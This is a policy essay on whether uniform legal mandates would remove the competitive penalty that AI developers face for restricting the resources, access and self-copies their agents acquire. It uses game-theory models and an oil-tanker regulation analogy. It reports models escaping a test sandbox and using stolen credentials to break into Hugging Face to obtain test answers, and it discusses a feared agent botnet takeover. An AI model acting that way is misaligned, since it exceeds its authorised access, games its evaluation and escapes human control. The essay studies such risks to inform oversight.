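# Uniform mandates to remove the competitive penalty on power-restricted AI

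## Power-restricted AI and the cost of restraint by one developer

A power restriction bars an AI system from acquiring or keeping resources, access, influence or copies of itself beyond what its authorised task needs. Power-restricted AI is any system that a company builds or runs under such a restriction. The restriction matters most for AI agents, which carry out multi-step jobs using software, accounts and money on someone's behalf. A developer that restricts its agents may lose customers to rivals that don't. One proposed remedy is a uniform mandate, a requirement of any legal form that binds all competing developers at the same time.

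An office manager might tell an AI purchasing agent to buy 200 chairs, at no more than $150 each, from the firm's usual suppliers. The agent needs to read catalogues, compare prices and charge the company card. It does not need to open a credit account with a new wholesaler, keep the card number and supplier passwords after the chairs arrive, hire another agent to negotiate, or leave a copy of itself running on a rented server in case the firm wants desks next year. A power restriction forbids these extra steps unless the manager approves them. It limits the power the agent may hold without making the agent less capable, and drafters must distinguish it from limits on what models can do or how fast they improve.

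The usual argument for these limits is that money, passwords, computing power and helpers are useful for almost any goal. An agent whose goal has gone slightly wrong therefore has as much use for them as one whose goal is right, and it is harder for people to stop once it has them. Developers cannot promise that the goals will be right. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic concedes that training may give a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values without the model knowing, and concludes that people must keep enough control to correct the errors. "Acting within sanctioned limits" is the first item on its list of safe behaviours. The document does not bind other developers.

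In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had gained access that their task did not call for. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the models broke out of a closed test environment, found an unknown software flaw that let them onto the open internet, and used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They broke in to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running on them. OpenAI had already confined the models, so the case also shows that a restriction does little if the engineering that enforces it fails.

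Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which he runs. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and the timing may well be wrong. Building a botnet would be a clear case of agents acquiring more resources than their task requires.

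Limits also make an agent slower and more expensive to use. Suppose the restricted purchasing agent finds the cheapest chairs at a wholesaler that sells only to account holders, so it stops to ask the manager whether it may open an account. She answers the next morning, and by then the price has gone up. If she says no, or never answers, the firm pays more elsewhere or goes without. Someone also has to build the approval screen and record who approved what. In the spring, when the firm does want desks, the agent has to ask for every password again.

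The absolute cost of a restriction is what a developer loses even when every rival has the same restriction. It includes the expense of the approval system and the jobs that customers hand back to human buyers because the agent asks too many questions. The competitive penalty is the sales, speed or investment a developer loses to rivals because it restricts its systems and they do not.

In a hypothetical market, two developers each earn $100 million a year from purchasing agents. Restricting an agent costs its developer $5 million, and if only one developer does it, another $20 million of its sales go to its rival. The developer that restricts its agent then earns $75 million, and the rival earns $120 million. If a uniform mandate makes both restrict their agents, each earns $95 million. The mandate prevents the $20 million loss to the rival but doesn't remove the $5 million cost of the restriction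 itself.

Real figures are scarce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gives no amount there and is describing the company's choices in general, not power restrictions specifically.

### The hockey helmet problem

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic description of people who want a restraint but will not adopt it alone in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). The paper begins with a 1969 Newsweek story, written shortly after a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green, a player for the Boston Bruins. One player told the magazine that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he did it because the others did. He said that if the league made them wear helmets, they all would, and nobody would mind. Another player,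 Don Awrey, vowed after seeing Green's injury to start wearing a helmet whatever anybody thought, but Schelling notes that he still played without one.

These are anecdotes, though a columnist in the Taipei Times (2005) wrote that players who vote in secret ballots almost always favour a rule requiring helmets. The players' reasons for not wearing them matter more here. Many believed a helmet would make them play worse and put them at a disadvantage. Others feared ridicule, and the Chicago star Bobby Hull gave vanity as the reason.

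A rule deals with those reasons in different ways. If players go without helmets only because they fear ridicule, requiring everyone to wear one solves the problem, and no player has a reason to take his off. Schelling points out that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. If the helmet really does slow players down, each still gains by taking it off, so a referee has to watch. Schelling distinguishes more generally between improvements that enforce themselves once people expect them and those that need coercion or an enforceable contract. A developer that sells the only agent that stops to ask permission may have a little of both problems. Its product looks weak beside the others, which a common rule would fix. The product also does less, which gives every developer a reason to cheat on the rule.

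In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both accepted it. The two invented developers don't yet face this dilemma, because each earns less under the mandate (95) than without it (100). For the dilemma to arise, restraint must also bring a gain that both share. Suppose each restricted product saves both companies a certain sum by reducing the scandals that drive customers away from agents altogether. The table gives the yearly earnings of developers A and B, in millions of dollars, for a large and a small shared gain.

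| | Each restricted product spares both developers 10 | Each restricted product spares both developers 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither restricts | A 100, B 100 | A 100, B 100 |
| Only A restricts | A 85, B 130 | A 77, B 122 |
| Both restrict | A 115, B 115 | A 99, B 99 |

With the large gain, the developers are in the same position as the hockey players. Neither will move first, since A would fall from 100 to 85 by restricting its AI alone, but both would vote for a rule that takes them to 115. With the small gain, they would vote against the rule even in a secret ballot. The public might still want it, because most of the harm from a runaway agent falls on people who own no shares in either company. So a uniform mandate can remove the whole competitive penalty and still meet opposition from every developer it covers, if the absolute cost exceeds the shared gain.

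With more than two players, Schelling asks how many must accept restraint before those who accept it benefit. This number, which he calls k, varies widely. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to cover its cost, however many others use the light for free. Whaling is a harder case because, if enough vessels hunt without limit, restrained crews cannot benefit however many of them there are, and the more they hold back, the more a crew outside the scheme can catch.

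Some benefits of power restrictions probably grow with the share of the market they cover, while others require every developer to comply. Each restricted product prevents some everyday damage, such as leaked passwords and surprise bills, so a rule that covers most of the market would do some good. But if the worry is that a single agent will seize computers across the internet, one unrestricted developer can remove the protection for everyone. That developer may also have the best business, because customers who dislike the restriction have nowhere else to go.

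For simplicity, Schelling's model gives every player the same payoffs, but AI developers' payoffs differ. A company with a large lead can survive a delay that would ruin a smaller one. Also, no body can impose a rule on every AI developer the way a hockey league can require all its players to wear helmets. Formal models of technology races can examine whether a common rule reduces the competitive penalty when firms differ.

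### How developers describe their own position

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. On 28 July 2026, employees of several of them published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement. The signers believe that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They write that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing it deliberately.

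The text had 1,134 signers on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 a week later (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026, *STATEMENT*). They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The experts Nolan consulted said a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. On this account, the companies want neutral guidance with government backing that can verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules at the same time, much like the helmet rule.

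But the statement is about deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, which is separate from restricting the power an AI can acquire. A developer could halve its rate of progress and still sell a purchasing agent that hoards passwords, or it could forbid the hoarding and keep training new models at full speed. The statement is therefore good evidence that people inside these companies feel unable to slow down alone, but much weaker evidence about power restrictions. The competitive penalty for those could be smaller, since firms may prefer a purchasing agent that doesn't keep their card number.

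Signing also required little, since the signers did not ask anyone to slow down now. Awrey's vow was sincere too. One signer, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published that September, Martin argues that the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

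Amodei does not think restraint always puts a company at a disadvantage. In his November essay, he accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, in which firms weaken their standards one after another to avoid losing business, but he also describes what he calls a race to the top. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is usually good but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in, which would mislead rival companies about how much it matters for hiring. If the effect is real, restraint brings a lone developer some business and talent, and a uniform mandate would remove that advantage along with the competitive penalty.

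His proposals of September 2026 also distinguish steps one company can take alone from steps it cannot. Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company. He wrote that common limits on the rate of unchecked progress need coordination across the industry, and that some forms of that coordination need government support. Particular power restrictions could fall into either group. Requiring an agent to ask a person before opening a bank account might hurt a product so little that a developer can adopt the rule immediately. A ban on keeping any credentials from one job to the next could ruin a product that customers choose because they never have to repeat themselves. Only restrictions that do such competitive harm need a uniform mandate to protect the developer that adopts them.

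### Four instruments

A statute requires every developer within the legislature's jurisdiction to comply with the restriction. The lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) after reports of agents hacking real companies. Liability makes a developer pay for the harm its agents do, so leaving out the restriction is no longer the cheaper choice. Amodei, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, wants both regulation and liability. A government can also buy only power-restricted AI and let each seller decide whether public contracts are worth complying for.

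Under an agreement, developers promise restraint to one another or to a government. Six AI firms made a similar promise in September 2026, when they signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of the terms as "police yourselves". Agreements can also conflict with antitrust law. Schelling noted in a footnote that people who manage to organise a disciplined choice among themselves may be conspirators setting up a monopoly. Antitrust law exists to stop such conspirators, but it can also stop developers with better motives from agreeing on restraint.

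## Testing whether a common rule would remove the penalty

Developers need a common rule only if they would not restrict their agents without one, and they will support it only if it leaves them better off. Both conditions depend on how much a restriction costs, how many sales it shifts to a rival and how much damage unrestricted agents do. Suppose two developers each earn 50 before any of these effects. Restricting its agents costs a developer 5. If only one does so, it loses 20 in sales to the other. Each developer that leaves its agents unrestricted causes both companies an expected harm of 10, through break-ins, lawsuits and customers who stop using agents.

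| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A 45, B 45 | A 15, B 60 |
| A does not restrict | A 60, B 15 | A 30, B 30 |

A lone restrictor earns 15 because it pays the 5, loses the 20 and suffers 10 of harm from its rival's agents. The rival gains the 20 and suffers the same 10. Whatever B does, A earns 15 more by leaving its agents unrestricted. The same is true for B, so both leave their agents unrestricted and earn 30 each.

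A rule that binds both companies raises each one's payoff to 45. Buyers no longer have an unrestricted product to move to, and each company avoids 20 of harm, though it still loses the 5. Each could still gain 15 by cheating unnoticed, so the rule has to make the loss from cheating larger than that gain.

The result changes if each unrestricted developer causes a harm of 2 instead of 10. Each developer then earns 46 if neither restricts its AI and 45 if both do, so both would oppose the rule. A developer that restricted its AI alone would still earn only 23, while its rival would earn 68.

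Buyers might also prefer the restricted product. If the harm is again 10 but 20 of sales move to the restricted product, a developer that restricts alone earns 55 and its rival earns 20. Both developers then restrict their agents because doing so earns them more, so no rule is needed.

With the original cost of 5 and sales loss of 20, developers both need a rule and gain from it when the harm is between 2.5 and 25. Below 2.5, they would prefer no restrictions. Above 25, each would restrict its agents even if its rival took the sales, because its own unrestricted agents would do it too much damage. The range is wide, but it depends on invented costs.

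### When trust is enough

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when companies in this position would hold back without a rule. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. In their terms, a company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, and defects if it doesn't. It weighs what it would earn from each choice by how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

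- The company is confident that its rival will cooperate.
- Both gain a lot if both cooperate.
- A company that cooperates alone loses little.
- A company that exploits a cooperative rival gains little.
- Both lose a lot if neither cooperates.

In the example, if A is certain that B will restrict its agents, A gets 45 by restricting its own and 60 by not restricting them. If A is certain that B won't, the figures are 15 and 30. Restricting leaves A 15 worse off either way, so meetings and pledges that only build trust will not change its decision.

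Suppose, though, that newspapers and large customers punish a developer that is the only one to leave its agents unrestricted, reducing its earnings from 60 to 40. Each developer then does better by matching its rival. If the rival restricts its agents, restricting earns 45 rather than 40, and if the rival doesn't, leaving agents unrestricted earns 30 rather than 15. Each will restrict its agents if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above three in four. A rule could work in this market mainly by assuring each developer that the other will restrict its agents.

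Askell and colleagues argue that regulation and liability reduce what a company gains by defecting and worsen the result when everyone defects. They think drug companies, which also profit from being early, most likely don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have already made selling unsafe drugs expensive.

They also admit that their analysis is pessimistic. It assumes that being first is worth a good deal, although later entrants can often copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a chance to build trust and to retaliate. Close competition makes cooperation harder, because a company that is level with its rival gains more by cutting corners.

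### A race for a prize

Those payoffs don't specify the source of the careless developer's advantage. In the race model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), it comes mostly from speed. Developers take a series of steps towards a large prize, such as dominance of a market. At each step, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or ignores them and moves faster. Along the way, the developers share a small income in proportion to their speed. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers that finish together split it. If the winner has ignored precautions, it may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains. The original model also includes a risk that a careless developer will be caught.

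Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, leave detection out of the basic game, because the other quantities are enough to explain the results of a short race. A short race is one in which the prize dwarfs any income earned on the way. In their main runs the prize is 10,000, the race lasts 100 steps on average, and a developer that ignores precautions moves 1.5 times as fast. Precautions cost 1 a step, and the market pays out 4 a step. With a disaster risk of 50%, their formulas give a developer these average earnings per step:

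| | Rival takes precautions | Rival ignores precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer ignores precautions | 76.2 | 38.5 |

This is the same dilemma as in the two-developer example, but a lone careful developer does much worse here because the loser of a race gets almost nothing. Nearly all of the penalty comes from being slow, and very little comes from the direct cost of the precautions.

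How readily a developer would accept a power restriction that its competitors don't face depends a lot on whether the restriction slows the developer down. Forbidding a customer's purchasing agent to keep the card number probably has little effect on how soon the developer can train its next model. Forbidding the developer's own research agents to start extra computing jobs without approval might have a large effect, and a developer would find it much harder to accept that restriction alone.

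The model also gives exact conditions for when a rule is useful. Two careful developers share the prize at normal speed, while two careless ones collect it faster by a factor of *s* but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of disaster. The pair is therefore better off with precautions when *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or equivalently when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

To predict what developers will do, Han and colleagues model a population that copies whichever behaviour earns more and occasionally tries one at random. Two developers who behave alike each win half the prize, while a careless developer wins all of it against a careful one. Careless developers finish faster but risk disaster. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, taking precautions earns more only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

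With *s* at 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, precautions spread without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, developers ignore precautions although all would be better off taking them, and this is the only range in which regulation is warranted in the model. From about 67% to 78%, a developer facing a careful rival already does better by being careful too, so the remaining obstacle is that developers don't trust each other to be careful. Below 33%, developers do better if they all take the risk, so a sanction on every careless developer suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited them. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) calls this over-regulation.

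A regulator could avoid this by punishing careless developers only when the risk is high enough, but it would need to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance, and Han and colleagues doubt that it can. They cite David Collingridge's 1980 observation that nobody can predict a technology's effects until people are using it widely, and by then the technology is hard to change.

The warning about over-regulation depends heavily on whose losses count. In this model, a careless winner loses its gains in a disaster and nobody else loses anything. Precautions are then a mistake whenever the risk of disaster is below 33%, as it would be for almost any ordinary commercial product. If outsiders lost as much as the developer in each disaster, the threshold would drop to 17%. If they lost 99 times as much, precautions would be worthwhile at any risk above a third of 1%. An agent that hijacks computers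 across the internet would do most of its damage to outsiders, so the low-risk result is a poor argument against restricting it.

### Promises that bind

The 2021 paper's own remedy is to punish only developers that break a promise. Before the race, two developers can agree to take precautions, but the agreement holds only if both accept. A developer that refuses can ignore precautions without punishment. If a developer agrees and then ignores them, either its partner or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. In the main runs, this cuts the offender's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so it falls behind the developer it tried to beat.

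Refusing to sign is not the best choice, even though a refuser can go fast without fear of punishment. Developers who are willing to sign take precautions only when their rival signs too, so a refuser never races against one of them that is going slowly. In the table above, the refuser earns 38.5 and never 76.2, while two developers that sign and keep their word earn 51 each, less any cost of making the agreement.

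In the simulations, signing and punishing cheats becomes the dominant behaviour in the lower part of the range of risk where developers need a rule. When the risk is low, most developers refuse to sign and keep taking risks, which is the better result in this model. When the risk is very high, most take precautions without signing. But punishment has to be effective. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers sign, break their promise and survive.

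This design is attractive to a rule-maker who doesn't know how large the risk is, but the model covers only agreements between two developers. Han and colleagues leave agreements among many developers to later work. With twenty developers, nineteen would have to drop their restrictions to deny a single refuser its advantage, and the harm they had agreed to prevent would return. They might well keep their restrictions and let the refuser profit. A foreign developer that a national rule cannot reach would be in the same position as the refuser.

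### When developers differ

The developers so far have been identical, but *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets them differ in skill and in how seriously they take the danger. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total performance, and the computing power it puts into safety reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts all of them. Better performance may make a system harder to keep safe. The equations have no neat solution, so the paper solves them by computer for many combinations of values. Its results are patterns that held in those tests rather than proofs.

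In one result, a higher price for computing power makes identical developers safer only if performance makes safety harder to achieve by more than a certain amount. If spending on safety and spending on performance bring equally fast returns, that amount is a 1% loss of safety for each 1% gain in performance. Below it, a higher price reduces safety because developers cut their safety spending along with everything else. So a cost that falls on everyone equally doesn't necessarily make anyone more careful. A power restriction is more direct because it specifies what an agent may not do and doesn't depend on how developers adjust their budgets.

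Their best-known result is that a very large subsidy for one developer can bring the risk of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. The other developers can no longer compete, so the subsidised one can spend on safety without worrying about them. But the result holds strictly only if the value of winning doesn't depend on how good the winning system is, and the subsidy leaves one company almost alone at the frontier.

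Small subsidies are less reliable. If one developer worries only somewhat more about safety than its rival, subsidising it may lead the rival to cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for it. In some of the cases that Jensen and colleagues ran, subsidising the less worried developer worked better, because it no longer had to cut corners to compete and its careful rival would not cut many in response. Modest government computing credits for developers of restricted agents could therefore make matters worse by leading their rivals to cut corners. A rule that also binds those rivals avoids this reaction.

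### Binding developers, deployers or both

An AI product usually passes through at least two companies. A developer trains a general model, and a deployer builds a product on it, such as a purchasing agent for offices. A rule could restrict either company or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine that choice with a game in five steps:

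1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the product's revenue.
3. The developer brings the model up to some level of safety. The cost is the square of that level, so each further improvement costs more than the last.
4. The deployer can raise the safety further, at a cost equal to the square of what it adds.
5. The product earns revenue equal to its final level of safety, and the companies divide it as agreed. If either company has dropped out, both get nothing.

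If the companies divide revenue equally and face no regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the deployer adds another 0.25, for a final level of 0.50. The table shows what the formulas give under different rules with the same revenue split.

| Minimum safety required | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the deployer | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
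| 0.50 from the developer | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 from the developer and 1.00 from the deployer | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Surprisingly, a minimum of 0.49 for the deployer alone leaves the product less safe than no rule at all. Without a rule, the developer has a reason to invest, because if it did nothing, the deployer would still add only 0.25 and the product would earn half as much. Once the law requires 0.49 from the deployer, the developer can do nothing and rely on the deployer to reach that level. The deployer accepts this because a tiny profit is better than none.

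A minimum of 0.40 for the deployer would do more damage, because the developer would again do nothing and final safety would fall from 0.50 to 0.40. A minimum below about 0.375 would change nothing, because the developer would earn more by carrying on as before. The harmful rules are a little weaker than what the companies were already doing, and they are also the rules companies are least likely to oppose. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a rule exists for every division of revenue that leaves each company a share.

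If the minimums apply to both companies and are high enough, final safety doubles and each company earns a third more than it did without a rule. A promise alone would not achieve this, because the deployer would earn more by breaking it. If the developer raised its model's safety to 0.50 and trusted the deployer to add another 0.50, the deployer would earn 0.250 by doing so but 0.313 by adding only 0.25, which would leave the developer with 0.125. The rule lets each company invest without fear that the other will take advantage of it.

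The three extended the model to include performance as well as safety and solved 49,686 versions of the game. Weak rules on the deployer alone again reduced safety, and rules that put roughly equal demands on the two companies could again benefit both.

A power restriction could backfire in the same way. If the law required only deployers to prevent AI purchasing agents from keeping supplier passwords, a developer might stop training its model to give up passwords after a job and leave each deployer to build a filter that meets the letter of the rule. Deployers would then pay for most of the work, although many know much less about the model than its developer does.

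In the model, revenue rises with safety, so the companies already have a reason to provide some. A restriction that customers dislike could instead reduce revenue. The developer also has no rival, so the model contains no competitive penalty for a common rule to remove. It is still useful for deciding which companies in a chain a rule should bind.

### Evidence that developers face a penalty

None of these models can show that real developers lose business when they restrict their systems, but company safety policies offer some evidence that developers expect this loss. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards it requires before releasing a model with dangerous abilities. Under the revised policy, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the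 risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy serves a similar purpose. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise and separates the steps Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry.

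A company that expected to lose nothing by being stricter than its rivals would have little use for such terms. But the terms are weaker evidence about the size of the loss, and they mostly concern safeguards against dangerous abilities such as bioweapons design, not limits on what an agent may acquire. A company that wanted to loosen its safeguards for some other reason would also find the terms convenient.

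OpenAI's clause resembles the behaviour that sustains agreements in the 2021 race model, where developers take precautions only if their rivals do. But in the model, a partner or an institution punishes a developer that breaks its promise, and OpenAI's framework has no such enforcer. Without a sanction, such a clause can as easily lead companies to weaken their safeguards together as to keep them. A uniform mandate would give OpenAI less reason to use the clause, since the law would require comparable safeguards from its competitors.

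In an older example, recounted by Askell and colleagues, Microsoft asked for regulation that would oblige companies to invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition. They explain that safeguards against misuse may cost a company more than they bring in if the law neither requires them nor makes the company pay for the harm.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI has also held back by itself, for a short time, while its close rival Anthropic carried on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave two reasons for stronger safeguards: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI had paused some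 of its frontier training and that Anthropic saw no need to pause.

OpenAI's pause in training had not obviously driven customers away a few weeks later. By 11 September, so many people were using Astra that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). This is weak evidence against a penalty, because a pause in training affects the models a company can sell months later, not the one it has just launched. Altman was worried enough about acting alone to talk to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui thought the companies might find it hard to agree.

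OpenAI then paused again without them, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (*Managing frontier AI risk*). In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it later described the decision as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind. That account gives no estimate of the disadvantage in money, customers or months of progress.

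OpenAI had a reason to emphasise the competitive penalty, because it made the remark while proposing limits that would also bind its rivals. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly asks for collective action by the leading companies together with "government interventions that shift incentives". But a company rarely benefits from telling investors that it has fallen behind, so it is reasonable to believe that the pause caused some disadvantage. The pause limited development rather than what an agent may acquire, however, so its effect is a poor guide to the penalty from a power restriction.

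### The race to the top

Amodei describes a race to the top, in which recruits' choices push rival companies to copy responsible practices. Such a race would reduce the penalty or even reverse it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them. If he is right, some restrictions fit the version of the two-developer example in which 20 of sales move towards the restricted product.

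In that version, competition can push developers to restrict their agents more than they would like. Suppose again that the harm is only 2. Each developer restricts its agents to win the other's customers, and both end up with 45 when they could have had 46. A rule would be unnecessary even if the restrictions greatly benefited the public.

Whether buyers will pay more for a restriction probably depends on whom it protects. An office manager may pay more for a purchasing agent that does not keep her card number, because she would suffer if it leaked. She has much less reason to pay more for an agent that cannot copy itself to a rented server, since the damage from such a copy would mostly fall on strangers. She may also be unable to tell which agents have that restriction. Askell and colleagues compare buyers of AI to airline passengers, who cannot judge the safety of aviation software. So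 buyers are likely to pay least for the restrictions that matter most for preventing a runaway agent.

Employees differ from customers because they can often see how a system works and many care about strangers. A company that needs scarce researchers might adopt a restriction that its customers would never pay for. But Amodei's account comes from the company that benefits from the argument, and he doesn't say how many recruits joined because of a particular practice or how often a rival then changed its own practice. Imitation can also be slow. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, and Meta took another 17 months to publish a comparable framework.

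Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more power to raise the others' standards, but that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He does not rely on the race to the top alone, and his November essay also proposes legislation that would require audits and limit the pace of development. The race to the top is a reason to leave some restrictions to the market, particularly those that customers can see and benefit from, but it gives little reason to expect the market to produce restrictions that protect only outsiders.

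### Measured costs

Few figures exist for what it costs to restrict an agent. The most concrete comes from Constantin, who reported that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required. Monitoring isn't a power restriction, but a developer needs something like it to notice when an agent has broken one. For a company that spends half its revenue on computing, a 20% overhead on all its computing would cost a tenth of its revenue. Monitoring only a few sensitive training runs would cost far less. If a company is turning away subscribers because it is short of computing power, any overhead also uses capacity it could have sold.

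Even this figure is an absolute cost, not a competitive penalty. No developer seems to have published how many sales it lost or customers it gained because its agents had to ask permission.

A developer could measure the effect of restrictions by randomly giving some customers an agent that must ask before it opens an account or keeps a password, and giving the rest the same agent without those limits. The difference in finished jobs and in hours people spend on approvals would show the absolute burden of the limits. The difference in how many customers left for a competitor would give a first estimate of the competitive penalty. A legislature told that a restriction would ruin a company could ask for the results of such a trial.

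## Writing a restriction and deciding whom it covers

A legislature or industry body can write a power restriction in four ways. It can ban an outcome, in this case an AI system gaining resources or influence that nobody authorised. It can require design features, such as spending caps and passwords that expire. It can require procedures, such as a risk assessment before release. Or it can limit a model's capability or the computing power used to train it. The table shows how each would apply to the agent that buys office chairs.

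| Form of rule | What an inspector examines | How a developer could obey it and miss the purpose | Useful work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on outcomes: no unauthorised accounts, money or influence | Records of what the agent did and what it still holds, usually after a complaint | Have customers authorise almost anything when they sign up | Little, if everyone agrees on what "unauthorised" means |
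| Design features: spending cap, expiring passwords, approval screen, working stop | The product itself, before sale or at any time afterwards | Cap one card and let the agent open a second | Purchases that need something unlisted and can't wait for approval |
| Procedures: risk assessment, tests, waiting period | Documents, test results and dates | Assess the agent carefully, then sell it unchanged | Almost none, though the product comes out later |
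| Ceiling on capability or compute | A test score, or records of computing power | Give a model just under the ceiling every password the firm has | Everything a stronger model could do, including harmless work |

### Oil tankers

Governments faced much the same choice when they tried to stop tankers from dumping oil. Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its cargo filled some of its tanks with seawater as ballast and washed out the others. About 0.4% of the oil, some 400 tons on an average ship, still clung to the tanks, and the captain pumped the oily water overboard before reaching port. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) describes two sets of rules against this practice in MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships.

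One set of rules limits what a captain may discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, discharged water must leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, the limit is 60 litres of oil per mile. The total for a voyage in ballast is limited to 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, which is less than 7 tons for a ship that carries 100,000 tons. The other set requires ships to be equipped with separate ballast tanks, so that seawater never enters the cargo tanks, and a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water.

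Mitchell found in *Regime Design Matters* that tanker owners obeyed the equipment rules far more often than captains obeyed the discharge limits. Both sets of rules covered the same countries over the same years, and both gave the industry strong financial reasons to cheat, so he attributes the difference to how governments designed the rules. A patrol had to find a ship at sea to catch its captain discharging more than 60 litres of oil a mile, and then only the country whose flag the ship flew could prosecute. Any port inspector could see whether a ship had the required tanks, and the port could detain it if it didn't. An owner would also have needed a shipyard willing to leave out the required tanks.

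The required equipment, separate ballast tanks, added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, while careful handling of the oil could save $17,000 a voyage. Oil companies preferred the discharge limits, and most shipping states objected to the equipment rules. According to Mitchell, these states accepted the rules largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. AI developers may well prefer a ban on outcomes for similar reasons, since it is inexpensive to accept and hard to check. Their support would therefore not be evidence that a ban will work.

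Inspectors could also check one of the discharge limits in port. A tanker that arrived to load oil with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped more than the permitted 1/15,000 of its capacity on the way. Inspectors could use the same kind of evidence to check a power restriction. When a purchasing agent has finished its job, an inspector can list the accounts, working passwords and running programs it still controls. If the chairs it ordered have arrived and nobody has a claim to make about them, an agent that can still log in to the supplier's site has kept access it doesn't need, regardless of what it did during the job.

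AI developers can remove a safeguard more easily than a shipowner can remove a tank. They can switch off an approval screen for one customer with a software update and switch it on again before an inspection. Unlike a ship, an agent may also try to get around its own restrictions, for example by looking for another source of money when it reaches a spending cap. So the controls have to be placed where the agent can't alter them, and inspectors have to check the running product more than once.

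### What existing texts restrict

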